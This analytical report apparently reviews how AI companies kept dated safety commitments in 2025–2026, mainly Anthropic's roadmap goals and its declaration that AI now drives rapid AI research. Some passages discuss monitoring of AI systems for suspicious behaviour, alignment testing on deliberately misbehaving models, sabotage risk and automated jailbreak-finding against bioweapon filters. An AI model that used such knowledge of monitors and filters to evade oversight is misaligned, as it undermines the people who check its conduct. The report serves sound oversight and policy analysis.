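xAI's answer on safeguards was weaker. It described two broad dangers, malicious use and loss of control, and the thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize" to manage them. It planned to make named people responsible for particular risks. But the passages that METR quotes commit xAI to very little in an emergency. If it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm, it "may" contact the police, cut off the accounts involved and shut the system down temporarily.

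xAI also stopped giving dates. In place of the three-month promise, it wrote that it planned to "continuously review and adjust" the framework and intended to publish updates. It then published two in less than a year. On 31 December 2025, xAI (2025) issued a version with a new title, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, just as California's frontier AI law was about to take effect. The version that xAI (2026) dated 30 June borrows terms from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

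### Did a deadline make any difference?

Three of these promises set a date for a result that outsiders could look for. Google DeepMind reported that it had met its early 2025 target, though we have only the company's word for this. In September 2025 it promised to update its framework at least once a year, and it released a new version less than seven months later. xAI missed its deadline by three months. Three cases are too few to estimate how often companies meet such deadlines.

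Companies did no worse at updating their frameworks when they had set no deadline. Google DeepMind had promised only to review its framework periodically and publish substantive revisions "as appropriate", but it published version 2.0 less than nine months after version 1.0. Meta said only that it expected to update its framework, and it did. xAI missed the one deadline it set, then revised its framework twice without a deadline. Nvidia promised regular updates and had published none by December 2025, but it can't be called late because it set no deadline.

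The companies' framework updates match outside events more closely than the deadlines in their own frameworks. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 and xAI's first draft both appeared within a week of the Paris summit deadline, and xAI's later versions came as new laws in California and Europe approached. The companies might have revised their frameworks at those times anyway. Still, xAI produced a draft for the summit and then missed its own deadline, which suggests that a date shared with other companies and governments mattered more to it than one it had set alone.

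Outsiders could also learn little about a framework's strength from whether it was updated on time. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 five months before an update was due. That version raised its security standard but deleted the level for which the company still had to provide safeguards. xAI's version was late but covered more models than its draft. The clearest downside of the delay was that, for three months after the deadline, xAI had only the draft, which exempted every model it was then building.

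xAI's deadline made its lateness visible, and journalists could report it without assessing the framework. Google DeepMind has since made its own clause harder to check. The 2025 wording was slightly ambiguous, because the company promised an annual update and then listed the changes it "may" make. Still, someone who found no new version after a year could have asked why. The current clause requires a review by 17 April 2027, so the company could keep its promise without publishing a new version.

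## What has Anthropic's roadmap of dated safety goals delivered?

Anthropic has set twelve dated safety goals since February 2026 and says it has achieved six of them, or four without the two it called "broadly achieved". It retired another after meeting part of it. The other five are still open, and the next is due on 15 December 2026. The goals come from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic created when it rewrote its policy and stopped specifying safeguards for future AI Safety Levels.

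### Why Anthropic stopped specifying future levels

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026. In the post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic said it had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the company could use its evidence to persuade other developers and governments to require similar safeguards. It expected to need governments for the highest safety levels, because it doubted that one company could stop misuse by states.

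Anthropic built its ASL-3 protections at what it considered a reasonable cost, and other companies adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic gave three reasons for changing its approach to the levels above ASL-3.

One was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests doesn't show that a model could really help someone make a weapon, so Anthropic couldn't argue strongly that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic could add safeguards despite the doubt, as it did for Claude Opus 4, but an uncertain finding was weak evidence to put before a government.

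Anthropic also complained that governments had acted slowly and now prioritized competitiveness and economic growth. Its remaining reason was that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards for higher levels. It gave the example of Security Level 5 (SL5), the top of RAND's scale, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions. RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community.

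SL5 is a poor example for the security level that Anthropic had committed to next. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, the old ASL-4 security standard corresponds to SL4, one level lower. Anthropic's post offers no comparable evidence that SL4 is unachievable. Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), even recommends roughly that level of security for the whole industry once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons. The SL5 example does support the narrower point that a company that promised to define and meet every level in turn would eventually have promised something it couldn't do.

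All three reasons count more against promising to meet a future standard than against writing one down. A company can publish a standard that it cannot meet alone, and Anthropic now does something like this. For each capability threshold, it sets out what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. For the industry as a whole, it calls for "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, and suggests measures that such an argument would probably need.

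In the policy, Anthropic also explains why it won't bind itself to the industry column. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up its promise before the problem had occurred. It rejected the alternative of defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to guarantee compliance, because it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

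### Honest revision or broken promise?

Williams and Freund wrote that their initial reaction was "rather negative", mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. They warmed to the rewrite partly because they had never thought a pause likely. The old policy also had an escape clause, which in 2023 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

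According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors didn't match them, whereas under the rewrite it starts with weaker ones and will add to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. They also saw a perverse incentive in the old rules, since declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could bring very expensive safeguards or a halt. They concluded that it was better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises that the company would not follow in practice.

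Zvi Mowshowitz's reply, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was much harsher. It called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He saw the levels as a way to bind Anthropic, so that if a safeguard turned out to be expensive, the company would have to build it anyway or admit that it hadn't. If a company needs only a strong argument and judges that argument itself, it can always find one when enough money is at stake.

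Mowshowitz also cited two other critics, Peter Wildeford and the pseudonymous aysja. Wildeford had argued that Anthropic's experiment in governing itself has largely failed if the company does not follow the rules it wants for everyone. Aysja thought the experiment would also have largely failed if Anthropic could not trust its own measurements of when to pause.

Much of this disagreement depends on how believable the old promise was. If Anthropic would have used its escape clause as soon as a rival pulled ahead, dropping the promise changed little. But if embarrassment would have deterred Anthropic from using the clause, the promise was a real constraint, and a voluntary roadmap is a weak substitute.

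Events have partly countered Mowshowitz's fear that Anthropic would no longer even consider a pause. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company had postponed the main training run for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, was moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and had paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quoted Amodei's explanation that the company's filters against misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

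Anthropic chose these delays. It had clarified in version 3.1 of its policy that it was free to pause whenever it saw fit, so it was also free not to. Amodei's explanation implies that the company has some standard in mind for the filters on its next models. In its 2023 announcement, the company promised to publish such standards in advance, but outsiders can no longer hold it to one.

### What Anthropic still owes

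The policy requires Anthropic to maintain a roadmap of "ambitious but achievable goals", to report whether it achieves them, and to set new ones when it does. Its periodic Risk Reports must also cover changes to the roadmap and any missed goals. The goals "are not hard commitments", so missing one would not break the policy, but taking the roadmap down or failing to report a missed goal would.

In the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) calls the goals a "forcing function", meaning public deadlines that push departments to coordinate on work they might otherwise neglect for commercial priorities. Williams and Freund suggested the company could have backed the goals with a minimum level of staff or investment. That would have been a firmer promise, and an auditor could have checked it.

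Anthropic may change the goals, but it promises to "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". This commits Anthropic only to trying, and it covers only one reason for weakening a goal. A company with too few engineers for a project can usually say truthfully that it has assigned them to something more important, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the company was unable to meet a goal or changed its priorities.

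Anthropic's promise about existing safeguards is firmer. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, it will maintain "equally or more robust measures over time". The baseline is its 2025 ASL-3 protections, with filters at least as strong as its first Constitutional Classifiers and access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the filters. Anthropic commits only to not weakening these protections. It declines to guarantee results, because attackers adapt and an equally strong filter may stop fewer of them next year.

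Outsiders rely mostly on Anthropic's own disclosures to check what the roadmap has delivered. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers one such disclosure, from the August 2026 Risk Report. Whether those chats broke Anthropic's promise depends on whether the contractors were exempt as trusted users and on what other controls applied to them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of the reports at first, because Anthropic was revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose.

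#### Matching a competitor's safeguards

Anthropic also promised to act if it has strong evidence that a competitor has put in place a safeguard that reduces the main risks significantly more than its own equivalent, and if it can implement that safeguard at comparable or lower effort or cost. It will then make "a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard", but will not necessarily delay development or deployment in the meantime.

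This forward-looking duty is unusual because competitors set the standard. It doesn't require guessing years ahead which safeguards will work, because someone has already built the safeguard. Williams and Freund thought it could encourage a race to the top and urged other companies to copy it. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic promised only to try.

Anthropic owes nothing under the clause if no rival improves, and the company that can afford the most expensive protections may be impossible to match at comparable cost. Anthropic decides whether the evidence is strong. The clause sets no deadline and doesn't require an announcement when a rival's safeguard qualifies. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra might have triggered the duty in September 2026, but outsiders can't know whether Anthropic thought it did.

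Two stronger promises apply to models that cross the automated research threshold. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, again delaying if necessary. Mowshowitz pointed out that neither promise covers what he considered the most likely situation, a close race against a competitor with weaker safeguards.

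### The record, goal by goal

The table combines the current roadmap with Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of completed and altered goals. The roadmap began with eight goals. Anthropic added two in April, when it replaced the goal of launching security research with a deadline for each project. It added two more in October.

| Goal | Original date | Changed date | Outcome | Who judged it, and what outsiders can see |
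|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch research projects on extreme security | 1 April 2026 | None | Achieved, announced 2 April | Anthropic; descriptions of the projects |
| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | Achieved 29 March; no successor goal | Anthropic; the report is internal |
| Extreme security prototype, phase 1 | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved"; physical controls left aside | Anthropic; a short summary |
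| Roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None | Marked fulfilled 8 July | Anthropic; the policy framework |
| Prototype for verifying model outputs | 30 September 2026 | None | "Broadly achieved" in full | Anthropic; a summary and a research post |
| Upholding Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | None | Retired 19 October, partly met | Anthropic; the constitution and model reports |
| Automated red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | None | Achieved 6 October 2026 | Anthropic; a summary of results |
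| Proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | None | Open | Nobody yet |
| Automated attack investigations | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | Nobody yet |
| "Eyes on everything" monitoring of AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | Nobody yet |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | None | Open | Nobody yet |
| Wide-ranging security improvements | 1 July 2027 | None | Open; two areas added in October | Nobody yet |

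#### Research on extreme security

By 1 April, Anthropic had to choose one to three ambitious security projects, start them, and set a timetable for each. It chose two. One was a small prototype showing how its research would work under extreme security, with isolated networks, tightly limited remote connections and matching physical controls. The other was "provable inference", a way of signing a model's outputs so the company can tell which weights produced them. This could reveal that an attacker had secretly altered a model after training.

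Phase 1 of the prototype required an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On 5 May, ten days before Phase 1 was due, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September. It wanted to use the staff and resources for its wide-ranging security goal, which it thought would improve safety more. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

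In October, Anthropic reported that it had made the inventory and built test environments to measure how much extreme security would slow its work. It now planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future, so the research seems to have reduced its scepticism. It had done little on physical security controls, "in favor of other work", but those belonged to the wider project. "Broadly achieved" is a fair description of phase 1, which required only an inventory and an analysis, and the test environments went further. The delay is harder to excuse, since the study was due by mid-May and took four and a half months longer.

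The May change is also a good test of the "strive to avoid" promise. Anthropic gave a plausible reason for it other than inability. The roadmap dated 5 May (Anthropic, 2026) also showed a deadline of 15 September, which the company corrected in July as a typing error. The log entry for the change had given 30 September from the start, which supports that explanation.

The signing project produced a prototype that works on the systems serving real users and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic also began signing all output passing between its internal systems, which caught one rare, harmless fault. The company renamed the work "inference verification" because several methods could provide high assurance and the old name suggested only one. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* lists a post about progress on provable inference, so specialists can examine at least part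 of the method.

#### Data retention

Some of Anthropic's customers have an agreement that the company won't store their data. This protects sensitive information but makes it harder to detect misuse, so Anthropic promised an internal report on how better retention rules could improve its safeguards. It finished the report three days early.

Anthropic promised more in the summary of this goal than in the details, as it had with the 2023 pledge. The summary said that Anthropic would "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals based on it". The details allowed the company to announce within six weeks that it would set none, and it did so on 5 May, within the deadline.

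Anthropic said it had begun a major project on data retention for certain future models and that other internal processes would keep it progressing. That may be true, but a public goal is meant to let people outside the company see whether the work is late, and the project that came out of this goal has no public deadline on the roadmap.

#### The policy roadmap

Anthropic promised policymakers a set of proposals built around a "regulatory ladder", with requirements that rise as AI becomes more dangerous. On 8 July, a week after the deadline, it said its Advanced AI Framework fulfilled the goal. The log does not give the framework's publication date, so it is unclear whether Anthropic missed the deadline or only updated the page late.

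Anthropic also promised that day to publish a replacement goal, which it did not do until 19 October. In it, Anthropic wrote that its framework had concentrated on stopping the deployment of dangerous systems, and that governments might also need to control the speed of AI development directly. The original goal had called for proposals to manage the industry's risks "effectively", so Anthropic marked it fulfilled before dealing with a risk it now considers important.

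#### Automated red-teaming

The most impressive result is an automated system that searches for jailbreaks in Anthropic's filters. Anthropic compared the system with the bug bounties it had run against its biological weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September. The company used eight questions that the filters should stop a model from answering and tested each on three generations of the filters, making 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests took weeks or months.

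Anthropic had expressed only "moderate confidence" in reaching this goal but finished almost three months early. The 24 comparisons are not fully independent, because they reuse the same eight questions. The goal also covered filters for both chemical and biological weapons, but the published comparison concerns only biology. And the goal measured the system against the combined ability of all participants, which the best single submission may understate. Even so, these objections probably wouldn't reverse the verdict, given a lead of 23 to nil.

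The system helps Anthropic find weaknesses, which the company must then fix. Anthropic had hoped such a method would help it stay ahead of large, state-sponsored teams, but a comparison with bounty hunters cannot show that the system does this. The company plans to publish a longer account.

#### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's constitution describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. The goal was to keep the public text current, check samples of training data against it, and assess whether models behave in line with it. The assessments had to use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and Anthropic had to test its methods thoroughly on models it had deliberately made to misbehave.

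On 10 July, Anthropic changed the deadline for updating the public text. The deadline had been 90 days after an internal update. It is now 90 days after the first relevant use, inside or outside the company, of a model trained on the updated text. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it makes the deadline later.

Anthropic reported on 19 October, eighteen days after the goal fell due, that it had kept the constitution current and had included interpretability evidence in all recent system cards. It said it had also tested its methods on misbehaving models, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It had stopped routine checks of training data because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and a later rerun again found nothing.

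Dropping a check that adds nothing is reasonable. The shortfall in testing is harder to justify, because Anthropic gave no reason for it and retired the goal instead of extending the deadline. Anthropic kept the 90-day rule and said it needed time to consider which alignment goals are most effective.

### How the totals change

Anthropic judged every one of the seven closed goals. The score depends on how much credit one gives its qualified verdicts.

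| Way of counting the seven closed goals | Achieved | Not achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Accept "broadly achieved"; count the retired goal as missed | 6 | 1 |
| Count only the prototype without physical controls as missed too | 5 | 2 |
| Count everything "broadly achieved" or retired as missed | 4 | 3 |
| Also require a recorded completion date no later than the original deadline | 2 | 5 missed or unproven |

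Only the data retention report and automated red-teaming qualify under the strictest count. Anthropic logged the launch of its security projects one day after the deadline and the policy roadmap seven days after, but it may have finished both on time. The standard in the third row is probably too strict for the signing prototype, which was finished on time and met the terms of the goal. Five out of seven seems the fairest score.

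The goals also varied greatly in difficulty. Starting some projects and writing an internal report were easy, and Anthropic had said it was "highly confident" of doing both. These steps prepared for better safeguards but did not provide any. Automated red-teaming and output signing added working tools, which matter more than the other achievements combined.

### Has Anthropic refilled the roadmap?

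Anthropic has kept the roadmap public and reported on every goal that fell due. It is harder to tell whether it has met its duty to set new goals when it achieves old ones, because the policy does not say whether each completed goal needs its own replacement. The number of open goals has fallen from eight in February to five. The data retention and red-teaming goals ended without direct replacements, while two new policy goals replaced one. In October, Anthropic also widened its main security goal to cover the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms.

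Alignment is now the only one of the roadmap's four areas without a dated goal of its own. The "eyes on everything" goal partly addresses it, since it includes monitoring AI systems inside the company for harmful behaviour. But the missing goal is awkward because Amodei has said that one purpose of delaying the next training run is to improve alignment.

As of 24 November, the latest entry in the roadmap's log was dated 19 October. Anthropic updated its main policy page on 2 December, and version 3.4 remained in force.

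### The goals still open

Two safety goals are due on 1 January 2027. The first, on automated attack investigations, is to build a system that can trace coordinated misuse across many users with little or no human help. Anthropic's first efforts cover only possible cyberattacks on some of its products. The second, called "eyes on everything", is to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Amodei has said that the training delay will continue if the company is not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. Outsiders could use the results of these two goals as a rough check on that judgement.

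The wide-ranging security goal is due on 1 July 2027, and Anthropic will count it as met if it completes a "strong majority" of a list of improvements. Anthropic redacted the public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, but all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the complete version and can check the company's claims against it.

The two policy goals may be the easiest to settle. By 15 January, Anthropic must either publish a proposal on the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) already outlines principles for legislation that include limits on the speed of AI development. According to Johnson, Amodei is open to capping the computing power used for AI research but prefers to block training and deployment until the matching safeguards exist.

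The proposal on embedded evaluators is due on 15 December. These are outside experts who work inside a company with deep access to its models. Anthropic already hosts evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and Amodei's essay includes the idea among its principles. The goal is more specific and requires the proposal to cover how governments can support such access, who pays the evaluators, what they need to see and how they stay independent.

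## Were Anthropic's planned safeguards ready as AI began to automate AI research?

Anthropic's planned safeguards were only partly ready. On 10 November 2026, the company told investors that it had met its automated research threshold, the point at which AI can replace its research staff or is dramatically speeding up AI progress. By its own account, it had finished two of the five safeguards that its policy lists for that point. Two others were in use but incomplete, and the fifth, central monitoring of its AI development, was not due until 1 January 2027. The policy did not require Anthropic to stop work while safeguards were unfinished, and the company called the steps it announced on 30 November voluntary.

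### What the policy ties to the threshold

The threshold is part of a wider category in Anthropic's policy, which covers AI that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now, Anthropic tests for this ability only in AI research, partly because faster progress there could make every other danger in the policy develop very quickly.

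Anthropic lists five safeguards for this threshold: ambitious research projects on security, "eyes on everything" monitoring of its AI development, systematic assessments of its models' alignment, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that works better than its bug bounties, and externally reviewed Risk Reports on all of this. The list begins "We will" and has no dates. Anthropic says in a footnote that the list only summarises commitments it has made elsewhere. The dates are in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are non-binding, so the company can cross the threshold before a safeguard is due without breaking its policy.

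Two firmer duties depend on whether a model is "highly capable", meaning Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the threshold. One is external review. Anthropic must give a Risk Report that covers such a model to at least one independent reviewer if the public version omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important. The reviewer sees everything except what the law requires Anthropic to withhold, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them.

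The other duty is Anthropic's promise to delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This applies when Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. The duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

This promise is narrow because it binds Anthropic only when it has clear evidence that none of its rivals is close. Anthropic will rarely have that evidence, since it can't see most of what its rivals are developing. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether promises of this kind apply.

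### How the definition changed

Anthropic has defined the threshold three ways since February 2026. The original test, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), was one sentence long. The company replaced it five weeks later in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and revised it again in July.

| Version | In force from | What meets the threshold | Pace used for comparison |
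|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | The pace of 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or a doubled pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and could lead to more acceleration | The pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI |
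| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | The same, except that more acceleration must seem likely | That pace, and also the fastest that Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without such help |

Anthropic explains a doubled pace with an example. Suppose that in a normal year, computing power grows 3-fold and better algorithms make each unit of it 3 times as effective. The effective scale of AI training then grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. At double the pace, two years of this growth happen in one, so effective scale grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold.

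In this example, if AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress and computing power kept growing 3-fold, the year's total would be 3 × 9 = 27, well short of 81. For the total to reach 81, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, making three normal years of progress in one. This is one reason doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily meet the threshold.

Readers of version 3.0 had been unsure whether Anthropic meant doubled progress or doubled productivity. Anthropic's policy page said that version 3.1 clarified this without significantly changing the substance, but the policy's changelog acknowledged "some substantive changes". One of these replaced the baseline, which had been the pace of progress from 2018 to 2024, with the pace at which Anthropic would now be moving without AI. Outsiders can estimate the old baseline from public data, but only Anthropic has the evidence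 to estimate the new one.

#### Why a constant pace doesn't count

Anthropic made the July change to settle a hypothetical case that had come up in discussion. In that case, a shortage of chips would have slowed progress from 9-fold a year to 3-fold, but help from AI brings it back up to 9-fold. AI has doubled the pace from what it would otherwise have been, which is enough to meet that part of the test in version 3.1. Version 3.4 also compares the result with the fastest earlier pace. If that was 9-fold a year, the threshold is still 81-fold, and progress is well below it.

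Anthropic wrote that the threshold should capture the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds up development further. In the chip example, the slowdown elsewhere could keep offsetting AI's contribution, so the trend might continue without accelerating.

That is a good reason if runaway acceleration is the only concern. But a company in this position would already depend on AI for much of its research, and its staff might understand less of what was going on. Progress could also jump as soon as the chip shortage ended. The policy covers part of this risk with a separate threshold for sabotage by AI systems.

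### Did Anthropic move the trigger as it came near?

Anthropic rewrote the definition twice in nineteen weeks. The July change could only make the threshold harder to meet, because it added a second comparison and required further acceleration to be likely, not just possible. This raises the worry that a company will find good reasons to adjust a limit when it sees its own figures approaching it.

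The new wording took effect on 8 July, a week before the cutoff date of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR, which reviewed the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

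In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

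Whether the July change affected that judgement depends on figures that Anthropic has not published. If progress without AI was holding steady, both comparisons give roughly the same result and the change mattered little. It would matter more if Anthropic had recently sped up for reasons other than AI, and the company said in August that it was fairly confident this was true of its 2025 speed-up. If such a speed-up were large enough and lasted three model generations, it would raise the pace that AI has to double. For example, if that pace were 15-fold a year instead of 9-fold, the threshold would rise from 81-fold to 225-fold.

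In Anthropic's favour, it was open about the July revision, which it explained in the policy's changelog and covered in the introduction to its *Risk Report* (2026) that August. More importantly, it still declared the threshold met four months later under the stricter wording, and it did so based on a forecast when it could have waited for firmer data. The revision may have delayed that declaration.

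Anthropic could change the definition again. It warned investors in early November that it might rewrite the policy, according to Ghosts in the Machine's news briefing *Anthropic* (2026), but the company had not done so by 2 December.

### How the threshold came to be declared met

The declaration appeared in the paperwork for Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of the same passage.

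- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development "until after it has occurred".
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It had not designated any current model as exceeding it.
- On 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

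Between the last two filings, METR published its own findings after months of work with non-public data from Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised METR's main estimate that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. AP (2026) described the finding as development moving around twice as fast as a year earlier.

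In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but was giving her own view, and she had not seen the unredacted report. The range makes her conclusion reasonable but not certain, because its lower end is well below a doubling.

Anthropic's declaration is compatible with its assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In the model's system card, dated 9 November, the company said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". But the policy allows the company to count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed. That is sensible, because test results show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished.

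A forecast is also harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included forecasts for future models.

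Two days after the declaration, Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The *Financial Times* then covered it under the headline "Anthropic's AI advances trigger new safety fears on eve of IPO". Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of that article, described Anthropic as having activated part of its policy. This probably refers to the same determination, because the policy has no separate activation step for this threshold.

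### What the policy required next

The declaration immediately triggered very few duties. The strongest duties apply to highly capable models, and Anthropic had declared that its pace of progress met the threshold but had not named any model that did.

| Step | Did version 3.4 require it? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether it has crossed the threshold | Yes, in the next Risk Report, due by February 2027 | Disclosed early, in the filing |
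| Say whether its safeguards meet the standard it recommends to the industry | Yes, as relevant, in the same report | Not yet due |
| Analyse a riskier internal model within 30 days | Only after finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly | No such finding in the declaration |
| Full external review | Only for a significantly redacted report that covers a highly capable model | METR had reviewed parts of the August report |
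| Delay development and deployment | Only if Anthropic is clearly in the lead, or if all rivals with such models have strong safeguards | Some delays, described as voluntary |
| Give evaluators access similar to an employee's | No | Begun with METR in October |

The external review rule has a gap. Since version 3.1, a company-wide doubling of the pace of progress has been enough to meet the threshold, but the duty to seek review still depends on a particular model crossing it. Anthropic could therefore publish a heavily redacted report in February, say that its research is accelerating dramatically, and maintain that no model in the report is highly capable. The Trust could close the gap by using its power to request a review.

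The promise to delay is easier to trigger, because it also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". The declaration was based on expectations of future models, so that condition may well have been met, depending on how soon Anthropic expects them. The promise also requires clear evidence that no rival is close, which is a harder condition to meet. OpenAI had judged in September that Astra was still below its High level for AI self-improvement, which suggests that Anthropic is ahead. But OpenAI uses a different test, and its rating of one model is not clear evidence about all of Anthropic's rivals.

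#### The voluntary steps

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Amodei announced the release pause on 30 November, along with the training delay of at least six weeks. In his essay, Amodei called the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral". This suggests that Anthropic did not think its promise to delay applied, since that promise would have made a delay compulsory.

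The steps only partly address the danger at this threshold. A pause in general releases protects the public from misuse of new models, but the acceleration comes from Anthropic's own use of AI. The training delay is more relevant because it postpones a more capable research assistant. Neither step prevents staff from using existing models to speed up their work.

The Future of Life Institute, chaired by the physicist Max Tegmark, had already condemned Anthropic that month for a "reckless race" to recursive self-improvement. In his essay, Amodei answered the substance of this charge by arguing that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not get there first and he believed AI could be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise. He also accepted that the industry now needed to slow down.

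Amodei's argument is a reason not to stop altogether, but a much weaker reason to let AI accelerate research before monitoring of that research is ready. The institute's criticism is strongest on this point, and Amodei partly concedes it by calling for legal speed limits.

### Which safeguards were ready?

The table shows where the five safeguards stood on 10 November, the day of the declaration, based on the roadmap results Anthropic published on 19 October.

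| Safeguard | Status | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious security research | Finished, "broadly achieved" | Physical controls; Anthropic had only begun to put the other controls into production |
| Better jailbreak-finding than the bug bounties | Finished | A published comparison for chemical weapons |
| Systematic alignment assessments | In use, with the dated goal retired | Testing of the methods as extensive as Anthropic had planned |
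| Risk Reports with external review | In progress | A report on the position since the declaration |
| "Eyes on everything" monitoring | Not due until 1 January 2027 | Anthropic had not reported it complete |

External review had improved a good deal during the year. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. A survey of how staff used the models was too small and coarse to show much about the risk, and the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic's November declaration described such a situation.

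Later reviews varied in depth. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR saw much more for the acceleration study. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team has since begun to receive access similar to an employee's.

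The missing monitoring is the most serious gap. Anthropic warned investors that as it relies more on Claude, it "may lose visibility across certain processes" until no person or group can easily understand and control them. The safeguard designed for that problem, "Eyes on everything", will arrive more than seven weeks after Anthropic declared the threshold met, even if the company finishes it on time. Until then, the alignment assessments and the existing monitoring of internal use offer some protection.

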